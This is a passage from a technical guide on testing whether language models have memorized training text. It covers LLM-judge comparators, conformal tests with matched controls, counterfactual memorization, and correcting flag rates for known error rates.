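4. **Tune and test on different material.** Choose the prompt and threshold on one part of the set, then measure the errors on another part, preferably by a different writer. Frias fitted one repair, which took word overlap into account, on one set of examples and tested it on two others. It scored 0.75 on the project's own test set but only 0.53, close to chance, on a set from a separate writing session.
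5. **Report errors by subgroup.** Calculate the true-positive and false-positive rates for each language, type of change and length of text. A comparator that is right about 96% of 1,000 pairs could still be wrong about all 40 translations among them.
6. **Freeze the comparator.** Record the exact model version, prompt, decoding settings and threshold. If any of them changes, run the whole set again and count the verdicts that differ.

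The subgroups have to be large enough. If a comparator makes no errors on 50 near-misses, its true error rate on such pairs could still be about 6%.

When real matches are rare, the tester needs a low false-positive rate, and a measure's AUC is a poor guide to its performance there. In the code experiments, every measure that Meeus and colleagues tried had an AUC above 0.80, including simple text overlap. Yet at a false-positive rate of 1%, text overlap detected fewer than a third of the functional copies.

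### When a cheap filter and a judge are enough

In a large search, the usual compromise is a cheap filter that selects candidates and an LLM judge that decides about them, as in NVIDIA's search for benchmark questions. Because the judge never sees the matches that the filter dropped, the overall share of matches found is a product:

overall recall = filter's recall × judge's recall on what the filter passes

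If the filter passes 90% of real matches and the judge recognizes 95% of those, the procedure finds about 86% of all real matches. Each kind of match should have its own figures, since an n-gram filter may pass nearly every light paraphrase but no translations.

Checking a random sample of rejected pairs is an inefficient way to find missed matches when matches are rare. If one rejected pair in 10,000 is a match, a sample of 1,000 will most likely contain none. It is usually better to plant altered copies of known items in the data and see how many the filter passes.

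A filter followed by a judge is enough if the filter passes nearly all examples of every kind of match that matters, the judge has passed its own validation, and a few missed matches wouldn't change the conclusion. These conditions often hold when a developer cleans training data or compares two versions of a model. The combination isn't enough to show that one person's address is gone from a model, since a single miss would make that conclusion false. In that case, the tester should give every output to the judge and have people read the doubtful ones.

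A second string check can sometimes greatly reduce the number of pairs that need a judge. For word problems like those that Barbero and colleagues extracted, a program could use embeddings to find the closest training example and then compare the numbers in the two questions. This would separate the loan question, which has the same figures in both texts, from the puzzle about Emily, which doesn't. Only pairs where the numbers agree but the wording differs substantially would need a judge.

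## Setting thresholds with controls and known error rates

A good comparator can establish that two texts match, but not why. Cooper and colleagues asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and it repeated 70.1% of them exactly. Each passage was in the prompt, so this isn't evidence of memorization. A control confirms this, since the model also repeated 70.6% of 3,000 passages from articles written after its training data ended.

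A published method has the same weakness. It searches for a short, often nonsensical prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With a slightly relaxed success rule, the search worked on Llama 2 13B for both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained.

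### Can a model complete text it never saw?

An exact match of 50 tokens seems much safer evidence. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, examined this in two experiments. In the first, they deleted memorized text and trained again:

1. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
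2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document, and kept the 151,598 cases in which greedy decoding produced the next 25 tokens exactly.
3. They deleted these 50-token sequences from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data and repeated the test.

They did the same with three other model sizes. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. A stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a memorized sequence, reduced this to about 1% but also deleted 31% of the training data.

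One of the surviving sequences is a question from a genealogy website about where the English Ragsdale family came from. The site uses the same text for other surnames, so a model can reconstruct the Ragsdale version from near-copies even after it is deleted. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a few randomly chosen surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. The sequences that survived the strict filter were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having memorized them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

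The second experiment used texts that were too new for the models to have seen, including a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. The researchers made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each text and fine-tuned models on them. In some copies, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones. In others, they randomly changed the case of letters, which changes most of the tokens. An n-gram search would find few or no matches in such copies, but even a model with half a billion parameters learned to complete a text verbatim from copies with half their tokens replaced. A dishonest developer could hide benchmark questions in training data this way.

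Liu and colleagues conclude that n-gram overlap is a poor definition of whether a text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues later objected to distrusting extraction because of such results. In their view, a near-duplicate of a training text counts as training text, so a model that completes the Ragsdale page has memorized it. They argue that a completion is good evidence when the model gives the text a much higher probability than it gives to comparable text it never saw.

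The two papers, which share an author, disagree less than this suggests. A draft page reproduced in the conference slides by Liu (2025), *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, describes completion as strong evidence that a text was in the training data, even if the text fails the n-gram definition. Most of the dispute is about that definition. Counting near-duplicates explains the Ragsdale page well, but not the second experiment. A copy with half its tokens replaced is far outside any small edit distance, so the Lyles article would still count as absent from the training data, although the model plainly learned it from that data.

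The first experiment also matters for unlearning, which usually aims for a model that behaves as if it had been retrained without the forget set. In the experiment, a model retrained without the deleted text still reproduced some of it. A developer who has to stop a model from printing an article therefore can't rely on matching a retrained model and has to test the outputs too.

### A threshold from matched controls

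Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison with unseen text into a conformal test, which depends only on how a score ranks among the scores of known controls:

1. Collect N matched controls, which are passages that the model can't have seen but that resemble the candidates in source, format and length.
2. Fix the prompts, the decoding rule and the score before looking at any results. The score can be the probability that the model writes the exact continuation.
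3. Score the controls and the candidate in the same way.
4. Calculate the candidate's p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

5. Claim memorization if p is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance.

If the model has never seen the candidate, the candidate is like any other control passage, so it is equally likely to have any rank among them. With 999 controls and the candidate there are 1,000 scores, so the candidate has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. For p to be 1% or less, at most nine controls can score at or above the candidate's score. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is therefore the tenth-highest control score, which the candidate must exceed, not just match.

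The number of controls, N, limits how strict the test can be, because p can't be lower than 1/(N + 1). With 50 controls, the lowest possible p is about 2%, so a test with a 1% threshold would never flag anything.

The 1% false-positive rate is also an average over all the sets of controls a tester might have drawn. The threshold from any one set is somewhat too strict or too lenient. With 999 independent controls and no tied scores, the true rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of sets.

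Since the test uses only ranks, a tester could replace the probability with BLEU, embedding similarity or an LLM judge's rating on a fine scale. A yes-or-no verdict is less suitable because it leaves no threshold to adjust. If the judge's verdict is yes for 3% of the controls, a yes for the candidate can't be significant at the 1% level.

#### How much of an extraction rate is predictability

Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024, after the training data's cutoff. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 or 50 exactly, under greedy decoding.

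| Length of continuation | Training passages completed | False-positive rate from controls | False-positive rate as a share of completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

About 24% of the apparent 10-token extractions are therefore false positives, in the sense that predictability alone would produce that many. The passages were in the training data, though, and the comparison doesn't show which completions came from memory.

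Longer continuations gave better evidence of memorization, even though the model completed fewer of them. When the researchers scored probabilities instead of greedy output and allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized. A 50-token continuation needed only about 0.000009, because the model almost never assigns even that probability to unseen text of that length. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the memorized share was 1.06% for 10 tokens and 2.64% for 50.

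Controls with recent dates can still contain older text. Twelve of the 5,000 controls did, and ten of those had very high scores, which raised the threshold. At the strictest level the controls allowed, removing the twelve increased the share of 50-token continuations counted as memorized from 0.44% to 3.06%. Contaminated controls therefore make a test miss memorization. The opposite error, overcounting, occurs when the controls are harder to predict than the candidates.

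#### A single book

For a single book, there is no population of passages to sample, so the researchers used a simpler comparison. They paired a book from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer book by the same author, removed quotations of older works from the newer one, and used the score of its highest-scoring passage as the threshold. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* scored above its threshold, while almost none of a thriller by Joseph Finder scored above the threshold for its own pair. This method doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate, because the overlapping passages of a book aren't independent.

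The probability thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. Passages that the model would write verbatim within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*. A tester who wants to know what users will see therefore needs a second threshold, based on a realistic number of attempts.

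### What the conformal test cannot show

The model may still have memorized a candidate that fails the test, because another prompt or decoding rule might make the model output it. Passing the test doesn't establish which document the model learned the candidate from, or whether that document had exactly the same wording.

Good controls don't always exist. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so a tester would have to use recent mysteries by other authors and state that they match Doyle's stories only loosely. If modern prose is harder for the model to predict than Doyle's, the actual false-positive rate will be higher than the stated one.

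The false-positive rate applies to each candidate separately. If a tester checks 5,000 passages that the model never saw, a test with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 50 of them. The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk among the candidates. To keep the chance of any false claim at 5%, the tester would have to use a false-positive rate of 0.001% for each passage, and would need about 100,000 controls to set that threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less demanding because it limits the expected share of false claims among all claims.

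### Comparing with a model that never saw the text

A tester can also compare models instead of texts, as in the counterfactual test for memorized code. The usual measure is a difference between two averages:

counterfactual memorization of a text = average score of models trained with it − average score of models trained without it

This rules out most other explanations, but it takes a lot of compute. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, trained 50 extra models to measure it for 50 short passages, and had to repeat this for each random seed. Deleting many sequences at once, as Liu and colleagues did, reduces the compute needed per sequence. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) goes further and fits a version of their exact-deletion experiment, with 1,000 memorized sequences, into a single training run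 shared with other experiments. An earlier checkpoint of the same model, like those Meeus and colleagues used for code, needs no extra training but may differ from the later model in other ways.

Tiwari and colleagues propose a substitute, prior-aware memorization, that needs only the model under test. For a prefix p and its continuation s, it has two conditions:

P(s | p) > m

P(s | p) / P(s) > n

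P(s | p) is the probability of the continuation s after its own prefix p, and P(s) is its average probability after thousands of prefixes drawn at random from the training data. A common phrase is fairly probable after many prefixes, so its ratio of P(s | p) to P(s) is low. The phrase "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski", which ends in the name of a well-known figure, scored 3.0, while a line of data ending in "South Atlantic Sea Zone" scored 4,052.

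In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55–90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The gap was widest for four-token names. On the 50 passages with retrained models, the ratio correlated with counterfactual memorization at 0.71, so it is a useful but rough guide.

The ratio screens out text that is likely after any prefix, but not text that is predictable from its own prefix. A model will very probably write "35, 36, 37, 38" after "31, 32, 33, 34", but rarely after a random prefix. The sequence would pass both conditions even if the model hadn't memorized it, as would a passage that the prompt asks the model to repeat. Matched controls would expose both cases. The method also sets n at the average ratio for some easily predicted texts, and this choice doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

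Counterfactual comparisons and matched controls can also disagree about near-duplicates. Suppose an article is on 30 websites, and a developer removes one copy from the training data and retrains the model. The new model will probably still complete the article, so by the counterfactual definition, that copy wasn't memorized. Cooper and colleagues would say that the model has memorized the article. The counterfactual answer suits a claim that one website's data made a difference, while Cooper and colleagues' answer suits a claim that the model can reproduce the article.

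### Why looser criteria need stronger controls

A criterion that accepts more outputs will also accept more accidental matches. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, gave three open models ordinary sentences that weren't in their training data, then searched the data for the models' replies. Most of the replies found there in full were short, such as "Thank you!". When only matches of at least 50 tokens were counted, the rate for these prompts was 0.03% or less, compared with 0.14–0.52% for prompts that were the beginnings of training documents.

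Allowing small edits has a similar effect. The larger OLMo 3 model that Meeus and colleagues tested completed 1.6% of the Python functions in one collection nearly verbatim, but its earlier checkpoint had already completed 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions met this criterion in the later model but not in the earlier checkpoint.

Controls have to meet a stricter standard when the criterion is semantic. A 2024 article about the Salem witch trials can be a good control for exact wording if all its sentences are new, but it is useless for testing whether a model has learned who was executed first, because older pages state the same fact. Controls for a semantic test need facts that are invented or newer than the training data. These facts should also be as easy to guess as the candidate facts. If the candidate answer is "teacher" and the control answer is "beekeeper", the model may do better on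 the candidate because more people are teachers.

### When most flags are false

The best judge in the code experiments caught 68% of real matches and wrongly flagged 1% of non-matches, so about two in five of its flags would be false when 2% of the items are matches. The table compares that case with a rarer kind of match, for 5,000 items:

| True share of matches | Real matches | Caught | False alarms | All flags | Flags that are real |
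|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 68 | 49 | 117 | 58% |
| 0.3% | 15 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 17% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between the two rows, because nearly all the items in both are non-matches. The raw flag rate of 2.3% in the first row is close to the true match rate, but the 1.2% in the second row is four times the true rate.

A tester who knows the error rates can correct for them. If TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, the expected share of flagged items is

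observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second row, this is (1.2 − 1) / (68 − 1), or about 0.3%. The correction recovers the rate but doesn't show which 10 of the 60 flagged items are real matches. Somebody has to check the flagged items to find them, which is feasible when there are only 60.

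The corrected rate is also uncertain. With 5,000 items, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points in the first row and 0.45 in the second, so the second result is compatible with no matches. An error in the false-positive rate is even more harmful. If the true false-positive rate is 1.2%, the corrected rate in the second row falls to zero, and if it is 0.8%, the corrected rate doubles to 0.6%. Measuring a false-positive rate near 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 labeled non-matches, far more than most validation sets contain.

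Controls reduce this problem. Suppose that the judge flags 2.34% of a model's outputs and 1.2% of the outputs of a reference model that never saw the data. The false-positive rate cancels out when the tester subtracts one rate from the other:

difference in true rates = (2.34 − 1.2) / (68 − 1) = 1.7 percentage points

Changing the assumed false-positive rate to 1.2% hardly affects this result. The calculation is valid only if the judge makes errors equally often on both models' outputs, so the validation set should include examples from each.

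### What to report

Readers can interpret a result only if they know how the tester obtained it. A report should include:

- The verbatim and semantic rates side by side for the same items, with the number of items that each criterion found alone.
- The controls, including how many there were, how the tester matched them and checked that they were new to the model, and their own match rates.
- The threshold and how the tester chose it. A threshold chosen after seeing the candidates' scores has no valid false-positive rate.
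- The comparator's true-positive and false-positive rates, the examples used to measure them, and the results before and after correction.
- The forms and languages of the prompts and outputs, the decoding settings, and the number of attempts per item.
- What a negative result does not exclude. If a comparator without false positives finds nothing in 1,000 randomly sampled replies, up to about 0.3% of all such replies could still contain a match it would recognize. If it catches only 68% of real matches, the limit rises to about 0.44%. Neither figure covers languages, encodings or kinds of question that the tester didn't try.
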